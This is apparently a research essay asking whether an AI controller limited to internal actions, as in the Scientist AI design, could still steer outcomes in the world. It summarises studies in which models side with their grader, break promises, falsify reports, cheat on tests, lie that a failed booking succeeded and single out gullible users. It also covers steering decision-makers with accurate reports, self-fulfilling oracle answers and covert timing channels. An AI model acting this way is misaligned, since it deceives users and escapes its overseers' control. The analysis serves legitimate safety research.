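| Metacontroller trained jointly with the base network | tries codes | success stays close to zero |
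| CompILE, an earlier method for finding subgoals | tries codes learned from raw recordings | success stays close to zero |

Each result summarises 30 runs. For the ant, Kobayashi and colleagues measure success relative to the expert agent, which completed only 70% of the test tasks.

A rough calculation shows why lasting codes help so much. The grid task consists of six colour pairs in a particular order, each drawn from four familiar pairs. If each code reliably completed one pair, random choices would produce the right order once in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ attempts. Training can find successes and build on them at that rate, but not at one in a million. The real codes are less reliable, but making only a few long-lasting choices also makes it easier to determine which of them led to the reward.

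This policy's interface only lets it change numbers inside another network, so all its actions are internal. It still learned to bring about results in the world where the body moves, so internal actions are enough to pursue an outside goal when the steered network acts. The restriction did not make the policy worse at this, since it succeeded where a method that could choose moves directly failed with the same base network and reward.

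Both worlds are simulations, so strictly speaking the goal was about another part of the computer. I don't think much depends on this.

 An engineer could connect the same outputs to a real robot's joints without adding anything to the list of actions open to the policy.

Freezing the base network stops the controller's training from changing the network that acts, and in this experiment it was necessary for success. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and never again, and it lost the useful codes. A frozen network that has learned from goal-directed agents gives a controller a stable set of behaviours to choose from.

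The experiment provides less evidence about what the policy was disposed to do. Its reinforcement stage used one list of colours in each world, with the squares and walls in new positions each time. A policy could earn the full reward by learning to issue the same sequence of codes in every attempt, without representing the reward or even the complete task. The networks were also small, and Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution because they designed the tasks to have the kind of structure their method exploits.

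A system that only answers questions differs from the ant in ways that probably matter. The ant's controller observes the result of each choice and can adjust for up to 500 steps, whereas the Explainer's work on a question ends when the system answers. The ant's base network also learned from recordings of agents pursuing goals, so the controller could trigger behaviours the network had already learned. The Predictor may well represent the goals of the people whose text it learns from, but its task is only to give probabilities.

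The Explainer also has less direct influence on the Predictor than a controller has on its base network. It proposes statements, which the Predictor can judge to be false or irrelevant, but a base network has no comparable way to reject a change to its own activations. The four-legged robot goes where the code sends it at least some of the time, whether or not the destination is sensible. A designer who wants the Predictor to stay neutral therefore has a good reason to let the Explainer communicate only through statements. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest trying their method on the reasoning of language models, but using it in a system like the Scientist AI would remove the Predictor's protection against such direct changes.

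### Reasoning rewarded by recorded text

The metacontroller's first stage shows that a controller can learn a good deal from fixed data alone. Two methods from 2025 apply a similar idea to language models by rewarding reasoning that improves the prediction of existing text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason before guessing the next piece of a text, and rewarded it if the guess matched the text.

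Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) used a finer-grained reward in *RLP*. Write $x$ for the next piece of text, $h$ for the text before it and $c$ for the reasoning that the model produces in between. The reward is

$$r = \log p(x \mid h, c) - \log \bar p(x \mid h),$$

where $\bar p$ is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model that does not reason first. Suppose a trial report is about to give its result, and the copy assigns the recorded result a probability of 0.2. A line of reasoning that raises this to 0.4 earns a reward of one bit. One that lowers it to 0.05 loses two bits.

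An Explainer could learn from almost the same score. Its action would be to propose a statement, and its reward would be how much the statement improved the Predictor's probability for something already on record. The proposal doesn't change the trial report, so it can't affect the score by influencing a patient or doctor.

Because this reward scores against recorded text, it also penalises statements that make the Predictor confident and wrong. One objective suggested in the 2025 Scientist AI proposal favours explanations that reduce the uncertainty of the answer, and taken alone it would reward such statements.

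Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that their method raised a small model's average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 19%. Rewards from fixed data can therefore train useful reasoning, so a designer can make a controller good at its job without grading it on real outcomes. But benchmarks measure accuracy, not what a model is disposed to do. A new reward on fixed text also would not necessarily remove a disposition the model acquired earlier. Dong and colleagues, for example, began with a model that had learned to reason by imitating another model, which had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

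### How a model's beliefs about its grader change what it does

To find out what a trained system is disposed to do, researchers have to put it in situations where different dispositions lead to different behaviour. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this to test whether language models come to follow their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

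The definition is broader than Turner's because it covers both a model that values a high score for its own sake and one that wants the score for a further purpose, such as avoiding modification. It excludes a model that earns high rewards purely by habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped. This model cheats, but it may do so without considering how it is scored.

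Højmark and colleagues used further training to change what models believed about their grader, because a capable model may suspect a trick if it is just told what the grader wants, making the test unreliable. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that described a world in which the grader rewarded a certain style of code. The documents stated the grader's preference but avoided describing how AI models responded to it, so that a model could not just copy behaviour it had read about.

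An early version of the method failed because a change in a model's behaviour didn't reveal whom the model was trying to please. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then gave it documents saying that European law required a certain style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply with the law. A model that serves its users might similarly infer that users like whatever the grader likes.

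The final method puts two authorities in direct conflict. One copy of a model reads that the grader prefers a feature $f$ and users prefer its opposite, and a second copy reads the reverse. If $R$ is how often the model's code contains $f$, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want not-}f) - R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{users want } f).$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The features were matters of style with no correct answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the measure identified the right authority for all three.

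They then tested several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users, leadership and a fictional European law against each other, the results changed comparatively little over the run, so the checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any authority they read about.

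Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't complete its task without it. One copy had read that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The last column gives the factor by which the belief multiplied the odds of breaking it (the probability of breaking the promise divided by the probability of keeping it).

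| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, and its written reasoning often made this explicit. The pattern was similar in a second evaluation, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

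The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as the 87% measured after it read that the grader rewarded completion. Those documents therefore did not make it less honest, but reading that the grader rewarded honesty made it far more honest. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general, whichever behavior the grader rewarded. The comparison between the two copies still shows that the belief about what the grader rewarded mattered, since both had read about honesty.

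These models write code and use tools, so they aren't restricted to internal actions. They are relevant because reinforcement learning also shaped how they reason, and the results concern how such training affects a system's aims. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding situations they tested, where models get a great deal of reinforcement learning and what the grader checks is often obvious. The checkpoints also differ from the public release of o3, which had safety training.

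A model's writing about its grader does not fully reveal this disposition. In evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their reasoning transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on the internal activations of its Claude models. A monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, which suggests that it had been using the representation to earn reward.

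The statements written by a controller like the Explainer may also omit part of the reason it chose them. If so, showing them to users, which Bengio and colleagues count as a safeguard, would not reveal whether the Explainer chose them for their accuracy or for the score it expected. Comparing copies of the Explainer with different beliefs could help answer this, because the comparison does not rely on the Explainer's own account.

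Training a model to cheat also made it follow the grader more. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had independently trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tests. On one of the style features, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the unmodified model and 86 for the version trained to cheat. A version of Kimi K2.5 that Redwood had also trained to cheat changed much less. This is consistent with Redwood's earlier judgment that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

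### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The o3 results come from one company's training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not replicate. The attempt was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 is a different model with a different training history, so the result does not contradict the original finding. It does count against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks will produce a reward-seeker.

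The variety of the training tasks may explain such differences. *Physics of RL* assumes that training strengthens any pattern of thinking that tends to go with high reward. A rule of thumb that suits one kind of task gains strength only when that task comes up, whereas "work out what the grader wants and do it" can gain strength on every task.

Suppose training consists of 1,000 tasks, and each success makes the pattern behind it 1% stronger. Reward-seeking starts out a thousandth as strong as the ordinary rules of thumb. If all the tasks are of one kind, the rule for that kind and reward-seeking grow by the same factor, so reward-seeking stays a thousand times weaker. If there are ten kinds of task, each with its own rule, 100 successes strengthen each rule to about 2.7 times its initial strength. All 1,000 successes strengthen reward-seeking, to about 21,000 times its initial strength,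 which makes it nearly eight times as strong as any rule.

The real mathematics is more complicated, since patterns compete and a rule may work on several kinds of task. But the toy model in *Physics of RL* has the same general feature. Reward-seeking can start with a very low probability and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when starting probability and task variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Each tenfold reduction in the starting probability therefore multiplies the variety needed for reward-seeking to dominate by a roughly constant factor.

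Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a more formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Researchers can use it to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and so test arguments that they had mostly made in words. The team tested the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines. Such measurements could help show whether variety favours reward-seeking in real models as it does in the toy model.

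A controller in a general question-answering system would have very varied training. The Explainer has to propose useful statements about drugs, banks, proteins and French verbs, and predicting what will score well could help with all of them. If the score came from users' approval, this strategy would mean learning what convinces people. If it came from recorded text, the strategy would mostly produce the same statements as an honest attempt to be accurate, and nobody could tell the two apart from the training scores.

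The difference could appear later, because a reward-seeker acts on what it believes about its reward. The o3 checkpoints changed their behaviour after reading documents about a fictional grader that had never rewarded them. An Explainer trained only on old patient records might similarly read in new training text that its developers now score it on how patients fare. If it had become a reward-seeker, it would then have a motive to influence doctors, even though no doctor or patient had ever affected its score.

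## Influence through answers that people act on

A motive to influence doctors matters only if the controller has some way to influence them. Under Premise 3 it has none, because internal actions do not affect the world outside the machine. The system's answer is the obvious exception, because people read it and act on it. But the controller writes no part of the answer, and it can't make an honest base network report anything false, so the answer's influence may seem to come entirely from the facts rather than from the controller.

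### Steering a board with accurate reports

Suppose a company's board uses an AI system to screen engineering projects. The board approves a project if its probability of being safe is at least 0.5, and before testing that probability is 0.3. The controller chooses which safety test the base network simulates, and ordinary code reports a pass or a fail. The board knows which test ran and how often that test makes mistakes.

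If the test always distinguishes safe projects from unsafe ones, the board approves 30% of projects. The controller could instead pick a lenient test that passes every safe project and passes an unsafe one with probability 3/7. The share of projects that pass is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of those are safe, so a pass raises the probability of safety to exactly 0.5, which is enough for the board to approve. The lenient test doubles the number of approvals, even though every report is accurate.

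Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, yet she convicts 60% of all defendants. She is not deceived, since she also knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, mention a drug company that chooses which animal tests to perform first, which is close to what a controller does.

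There is a ceiling on this kind of influence. Write $\mu$ for the prior probability that a project is safe, $t$ for the board's threshold and $a$ for the probability of approval. If the board reasons correctly, its belief, averaged over all the reports it might receive, equals its prior. Its belief is at least $t$ whenever it approves and at least 0 whenever it rejects, so

$$\mu \ge a\,t + (1-a)\cdot 0, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad a \le \frac{\mu}{t}.$$

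The ceiling here is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The lenient test reaches it, so no choice of tests can do better. It does so because a pass is only just convincing enough and a fail proves that the project is unsafe.

This ceiling falls as the board becomes more demanding and, unlike the factor-of-$N$ bound, does not rise when the system has more possible answers. If the board could commit to a threshold of 0.9, the controller could get at most a third of projects approved, and at least nine in ten of those would be safe.

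The table compares the tests. The value to the board counts +1 for approving a safe project and −1 for approving an unsafe one. The error is the average squared difference between the board's final probability that the project is safe and the truth (1 if safe, 0 if unsafe).

| Test | Projects approved | Value to the board | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Lenient | 60% | 0 | 0.15 |
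| Fully revealing | 30% | 0.3 | 0 |

The board learns something from the lenient test but ends up no better off than if it had rejected every project without looking, and all of the benefit goes to whoever wants approvals.

This depends on the board making a yes-or-no decision. If the board funded each project in proportion to the probability that it was safe, average funding would be 30% of the maximum under every test, and the controller would gain nothing by choosing a lenient one.

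Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender, here the controller, commits to a test before seeing the result and cannot distort the result afterwards. They admit this is a strong assumption but give real cases that come close, such as medical trials whose designs researchers must register in advance. A trained controller also comes close, because once training stops, a fixed rule determines which test it picks and separate code reports the result. The board can measure how lenient the rule is by running the same controller on old projects already known to be safe or unsafe, which would be hard to do with a prosecutor. As with the bank forecasts, the controller needs only a training score that rises with approvals, not an understanding of its effect on people.

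Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with less power to commit can never gain more, so the ceiling also applies to a controller that developers keep updating. But the ceiling assumes that readers understand how the system generated the information and respond rationally, which is what "Bayesian" means in Kamenica (2019). If a board took every pass as proof of safety, the controller could get everything approved by picking a test that nothing could fail.

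Nobody could calculate the ceiling for most real questions. *Bayesian persuasion*, a post about persuasive AI by the economist Tadepalli, brings the model to the attention of AI safety researchers. A commenter on the post expects that listing all the possible states of the world would usually be impossible in practice. Designers can still learn from the model that a system can steer people a good deal while reporting accurately.

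### Stopping while ahead

A controller that can't choose the test may still be able to choose when to stop it. Suppose it flips a fair coin up to three times and stops as soon as heads are ahead. Heads finish ahead if the first flip is heads (probability 1/2) or if the flips are tails, heads, heads (probability 1/8). Every report is true, but the system reports "mostly heads" with probability 5/8, compared with 1/2 if it always flipped three times. With up to 99 flips, the probability rises to about 0.92.

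An estimator that has the full record can correct for this. In four out of five cases, "mostly heads" describes a single flip, which is weak evidence about the coin. The estimator doesn't need the stopping rule, because the rule depends only on flips already in the record. If the controller also used something the record leaves out, such as a note in the project's file, its decision to stop would be evidence too, and the estimator would have to account for it.

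But the controller can still raise the number of approvals even when the board sees the full record. Suppose the board's system can run a rough simulation that gives the right verdict seven times in ten. A single favourable verdict multiplies the odds that a project is safe by 7/3, which raises the probability from 0.3 to exactly 0.5. With three runs for every project, the board approves 39% of projects. If the controller instead stops as soon as favourable verdicts outnumber unfavourable ones, with at most three runs, the board approves 51%, even though it sees every verdict and draws the right conclusion each time.

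With no limit on the number of runs, a safe project is certain to get ahead eventually, and an unsafe one does so with probability 3/7. These are the pass rates of the lenient test, so approvals reach the ceiling of 60%. A controller could therefore reach the ceiling by choosing only whether to run one more step, which is the simplest internal action. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite an earlier model, by Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo, in which the sender also gains by controlling a flow of public yes-or-no signals.

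### What a neutral estimator removes

LawZero argues that a biased controller, or generator, does little harm if a neutral estimator judges what it proposes. Fornasiere and colleagues place their design in a computer science tradition that pairs powerful but untrusted provers with limited but trustworthy verifiers. A verifier can use a prover's advice without trusting the prover because it checks the proof itself. Fornasiere and colleagues do not apply the persuasion model to their design, so the argument that follows is an inference from that model, not a published finding about the Scientist AI.

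The reply works against false or exaggerated arguments. If the Explainer proposes that a project is safe because its designer is famous, a neutral estimator can correctly give that argument little weight. But a verifier checks only the proof it is given, and cannot judge the results of tests that nobody ran. In the board example, a neutral estimator returns 0.5 after a pass and 0 after a fail, and both numbers are correct. They are perfectly calibrated, meaning that half of the projects rated 0.5 are safe, so an auditor who compared the system's probabilities with what happened would find nothing wrong.

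The remaining steering comes from the Predictor's imperfection, as the Explainer's influence does in the drug example. A Predictor that matched the Bayesian posterior would already account for the result of every simulation that anyone could run on its data, so the choice of simulation would give it no new information. Better Predictors should therefore be harder for the controller to persuade.

Naming the test that ran helps in some cases. Suppose the controller has no lenient test but can choose at random between a thorough test and a superficial one that every project passes. If it picks the superficial one with probability 3/7 and the system reports only "passed", it gets the same 60% approval as before. If the report also names the test, a superficial pass leaves the board's probability at 0.3, and the board rejects the project. Approvals then fall to 4/7 × 0.3, or about 17%, which is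 worse for the controller than the 30% it would get by always using the thorough test. Naming the test doesn't help when the controller uses a single lenient test, because the board already knew the test was lenient and approved anyway.

Designers could also remove the controller's choice by writing ordinary code that fixes the number of simulations in advance or requires certain tests for every project, though this would take more computing. Alternatively, they could use the training score. As the table shows, squared error distinguishes the revealing test from the lenient one, while calibration does not. A controller trained to reduce squared error on old projects will therefore choose the revealing test when both take the same amount of computing. The neutral estimator thus protects better when the controller has no motive to steer than when it does, although LawZero presents the estimator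 as a reason to tolerate a biased generator.

### Answers that make themselves true

In the board example, a project is safe or unsafe whatever the system announces. Sometimes the announcement changes the fact, and then honesty may not determine the answer. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) counts this among the basic problems with AI oracles, which are systems that only answer questions. It also says that an AI without awareness of its own situation could produce a self-fulfilling prophecy, so the problem doesn't require scheming.

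In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1, funding and effort fall until the probability is 0.1, while an announcement of 0.9 makes everyone work harder and raises the probability to 0.9. An announcement of 0.8 would also come true, but it is unstable, because a slightly different number would start a drift towards 0.1 or 0.9.

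Write $g(q)$ for the probability of success once the oracle has announced $q$. An answer is self-consistent if

$$g(q) = q,$$

and here three answers qualify. Accuracy cannot choose between the extremes. If developers graded answers on what happened, using squared error, the expected error would be $q(1-q)$, which is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9. Training would be indifferent between ruining the start-up and making it succeed, unlike in the bank example, where one forecast scored better. It would avoid 0.8, whose expected error is 0.16, only because the result is harder to predict.

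A controller could easily end up making this choice. Suppose the system starts with a guess, predicts what would happen if it announced that number, uses the prediction as its next guess, and repeats this until the number settles. It settles at 0.1 if the first guess is below 0.8 and at 0.9 if the first guess is above. A controller that picks the first guess, or picks a consideration that shifts it, decides which outcome the founder gets without affecting the accuracy of the answer.

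Bengio and colleagues impose the same self-consistency condition on published predictions and acknowledge that several answers may satisfy it, or none. They leave the choice to ordinary code outside the Predictor, and this code must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. One acceptable criterion is the lowest predicted probability of harm. If no answer is self-consistent, the code can pick one that comes close.

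This is an improvement, because people can read such a rule and argue about it. But the rule may not entirely exclude the controller. The list of self-consistent answers depends on how the Predictor expects investors to react, and an imperfect Predictor's expectations can depend on what the Explainer brings up. The controller could therefore influence the list from which the audited rule selects an answer.

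### Questions about a world where nobody reads the answer

A more radical remedy is to make the system answer as if nobody would ever see the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle that works as follows. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic process later compares it with what happened and calculates a reward. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. If $E$ stands for the event that the answer stays hidden and $F$ for the quantity in question, the best answer is

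$$o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E],$$

the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the prediction. The oracle can't raise its reward by influencing readers, because it earns something only when there are none.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors could see a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 without a prediction therefore made 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. The self-consistent prediction for this company is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual answer can therefore be far from any prediction that would come true once published.

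Heitzig objects that anyone who reads the answer knows its premise is false. A founder who wants to know what will happen after her investors see the forecast has little use for a forecast about a world in which they never see it. This seems right for the start-up, but sometimes people need a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that if we ask an oracle to identify future risks, we want its predictions to be self-defeating, because we hope to prevent what it predicts. The paper also describes a variant that hides answers only inside the model the system uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away real ones.

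The original design has practical drawbacks. If the question is whether a treatment works, someone has to test the treatment when the answer stays hidden, or the process cannot calculate the reward. Users also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world shaped by the second one's answer.

Fornasiere and colleagues would use a different counterfactual question during training, asking the estimator how likely an event would be if the estimator answered $q$, for many values of $q$. This would map the reaction $g$ without rewarding the estimator for any particular reaction, but they say that making these estimates accurate remains an open problem.

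### Forecasts for each possible response

A forecast can also make itself wrong. Suppose an oracle predicts many Covid-19 cases, so the government imposes social distancing and there are few. If the oracle instead predicts few cases, the government does nothing and there are many. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses a simple version of this case in which no single forecast is right. It proposes forecasting the outcome separately for each response. The oracle would predict many cases without distancing and few with it, and both predictions would stay correct whatever the government decides.

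This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. If a forecast of many cases also frightened people into staying at home whatever the government did, the forecast would have to account for that response too. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables affect which, we cannot be sure that a correct forecast exists unless the listed responses block every path from the forecast to the outcome.

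Correct forecasts may not earn the best score. Suppose a manager chooses between two projects that succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, and always picks the one with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the manager picks the better project and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the better project and 0.25 for the worse one, the manager picks the worse project and the expected error is only about 0.19. The forecaster is scored only on the chosen project, whose forecast is correct, so the false forecast is never tested.

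Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot, in general, guarantee honest forecasts in this setting, and they offer two ways around the problem. The first uses the manager's payoff as the forecaster's score. This encourages good decisions, but it rewards the system for outcomes, which is not allowed in consequence-invariant training. The second removes the part of the error that comes from unavoidable uncertainty, so an easy question no longer scores better than a hard one. The lie then brings no advantage, but it is penalised only if the manager sometimes picks the other project anyway. This method also requires at least two observed outcomes for each response.

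A controller trained on old records would not have the forecaster's incentive, but somebody still has to decide which responses appear in the forecast. If the controller decides, it has some freedom to influence the manager. For example, if it never mentions a third project, the manager may not think of it.

### Answering with a set, or not at all

Heitzig's own remedy is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. Whichever part of the set readers believe, the resulting probability must also be in the set, and the set may contain only probabilities that arise this way. Many sets can meet this condition, and Heitzig proposes the smallest. In simple cases, a program can find it by starting with the probability that would result if the oracle refused to answer. The program then predicts the probability that would result from each selection readers could make from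 the set, adds any new ones, and repeats until no more appear. Some questions require an infinite process, which Heitzig shows how to approximate.

In the worked example, the start-up has a 0.4 chance if the oracle refuses to answer. Because 0.4 is below the unstable point at 0.8, the set grows downward. It ends up containing every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered values up to 0.40, but neither of the two optimistic answers. A second version of the rule starts from every self-consistent number and gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. Heitzig describes choosing between the two versions as a real modelling decision, so a person still has to make it, but only once and in public.

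The rule leaves nothing to choose once the predicted reactions are fixed, but a controller that could influence those predictions might still matter a great deal. If the predicted chance without an answer were 0.85 instead of 0.4, the smallest set would grow towards 0.9 and leave out 0.1. The broader version avoids this, but telling a founder that her chance is between 0.1 and 0.9 gives her little information.

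None of these remedies changes the board example, because a project's safety doesn't depend on the announcement. The hidden-answer question and the question for each response get the same reply as before, and Heitzig proves that the set shrinks to a single number when the answer has no effect on the event. The remedies were designed for self-fulfilling predictions, and a controller can persuade people without making one.

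A system may also decline to answer, as the Scientist AI does when its guardrail withholds a risky answer. Bengio and colleagues point out that this assumes withholding is the cautious option, which may be false if a doctor has to treat someone within the hour. Heitzig suggests using a set of harm estimates to add a third option, which is to pass the question to someone else.

Readers can also learn from silence. Suppose a project has a 0.6 chance of being safe, so the board approves it by default, and a test reveals whether it is safe. If the system stays silent whenever the project fails the test, a board that treats silence as no news will approve every project, while a board that understands the rule will infer that the project failed. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that letting the sender hide results does not change the possible outcomes, as long as its messages are verifiable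 and the receiver knows which test it chose. Abstention is therefore safest when the system publishes its reasons for abstaining, or at least how often it abstains.

### Oracles with few possible answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people have judged safe in advance. They mainly worry that an extremely intelligent system might persuade people to release it, and a system that can only reply "yes" or "no" has little opportunity to do so. They require that the oracle optimize only the reward for its next answer, because otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

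The same problem arises with several oracles. Suppose designers think that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so identifying one takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. The combined answer may not be safe, even though each half is within the 5-bit limit. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend checking and rewarding the first oracle's half before running the second, which is possible only if someone can verify half an answer.

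A controller limited to a short list of answers can still persuade people. The board received only one bit, a pass or a fail, and the controller still doubled approvals. Answers from a short list can also be self-fulfilling. If investors buy whichever stock an oracle names, naming it may push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had said nothing. They consider a question worst when an oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it.

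One proposal for questions such as which research project to fund is to fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice does. The comparison makes it easier to tell a good recommendation from one that succeeded only because it brought the project funding. The reward still depends on real events, so using it for a controller would give the controller an incentive to influence those events.

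### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide direct evidence in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on people's reactions can produce manipulation. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one scenario, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the users couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another scenario, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

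In simulated therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement and gave those users backgrounds that suggested gullibility. The model also learned to recognise these users and give them this encouragement, while treating the others appropriately. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

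These results came from simulated users and a model that is now very old. Later studies measured different things but point the same way. Bengio and colleagues cite research from 2026 on chatbots whose flattery can harm psychologically vulnerable users by validating dangerous beliefs or plans. In the o3 experiments of the same year, a much stronger model showed a related tendency, siding more with its grader and against its users as training went on.

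A controller that doesn't write the answer has fewer ways to manipulate users. It can't claim that a failed booking succeeded if the base network is honest and ordinary code reports the error. But it could in effect leave out the drawbacks by never asking the base network to consider them. It could also raise doubts about the trip by proposing that the network check the weather in New York, even though the forecast might be accurate. The persuasion model suggests that a neutral estimator would limit how much this could sway careful readers, but Williams and colleagues' model learned to target the least careful users.

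Whether a controller would learn this depends on its reward and on what it can observe. If its score came from users' ratings and it could infer something about the user from the question, it would have the same incentive as the language model and some of the same information. Developers could test for this by training an Explainer on simulated ratings while keeping the Predictor fixed, then comparing which considerations it raises for gullible users and for independent ones. An average over all users could look normal even if the controller consistently withheld the drawbacks from the 2% who most needed to hear them.

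## Running time and computing load as channels

Even if a controller had no influence over the content of an answer, its choices would affect how long the user waited, how much electricity the machine used, how much data moved through its memory and how fast other programs on it ran. Taken literally, premise 3 is therefore false of every physical computer, but these effects may be too small or too hard to exploit to serve a world-directed goal.

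A side channel is a way a computation carries information or has effects other than through its intended output. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run an untrusted program without letting it pass the customer's data to the program's owner. Even if the operating system stops a program that calculates income tax from writing files or sending messages, the program could encode the customer's income in the size of its bill. It could also alternate between heavy and light computing, and the owner could read the pattern from the speed of another program on the same machine. Lampson called this kind of effect on the system's load a covert channel, because it is "not intended for information transfer at all".

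Researchers now often distinguish covert channels from side channels by intent. *The Last Mile* (Cock, Ge and colleagues, 2014) treats leakage through a covert channel as intentional and through a side channel as unintentional. A controller that runs longer on hard questions reveals their difficulty by accident, through a side channel. If it had learned to vary its running time to send signals, the same delays would form a covert channel.

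### What running time already reveals

A system that adapts its computing to the question almost inevitably has a side channel, because its running time depends on what the user asked. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) tested methods that let a language model do less work on easy text. On open-source systems, an observer who saw only when encrypted packets arrived could identify the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or help with code, with more than 90% precision. Another method trains a network to skip some of its own layers, which makes part of the network a controller. Carlini and Nasr could not test this method because its code was not public, but they were confident from its design that it would leak. Methods that speed up every input equally, such as storing numbers less precisely, do not create this channel.

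Timing is a fairly weak source of information compared with the text itself. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise encrypted conversations about the legality of money laundering across 28 language models. The classifiers averaged 70–72% using only timing and 93–97% using only packet sizes, on a measure where guessing scores about 50%. Packet size depends mainly on the words of the answer, which a controller may not choose.

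A reader who times an answer can also learn something about its reliability that isn't in the text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), all four models tested took longer to give wrong answers than right ones, probably in part because harder questions take longer.

A program's memory traffic can reveal information to other programs. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, ran a language model on one graphics processor and an observing program on another in the same machine. The observing program timed only its own use of the shared memory. Those timings let it rank the model's answers by length almost perfectly and, for models whose refusals are brief, often detect when the model had refused a request. The signal depended mostly on how many different areas of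 memory the model used, not on how fast it moved data. A controller that decides what to read and which sub-networks to run could well change that number. But the method failed on about a third of fresh runs, and one commercial-grade setup with irregular traffic leaked too little information to be useful.

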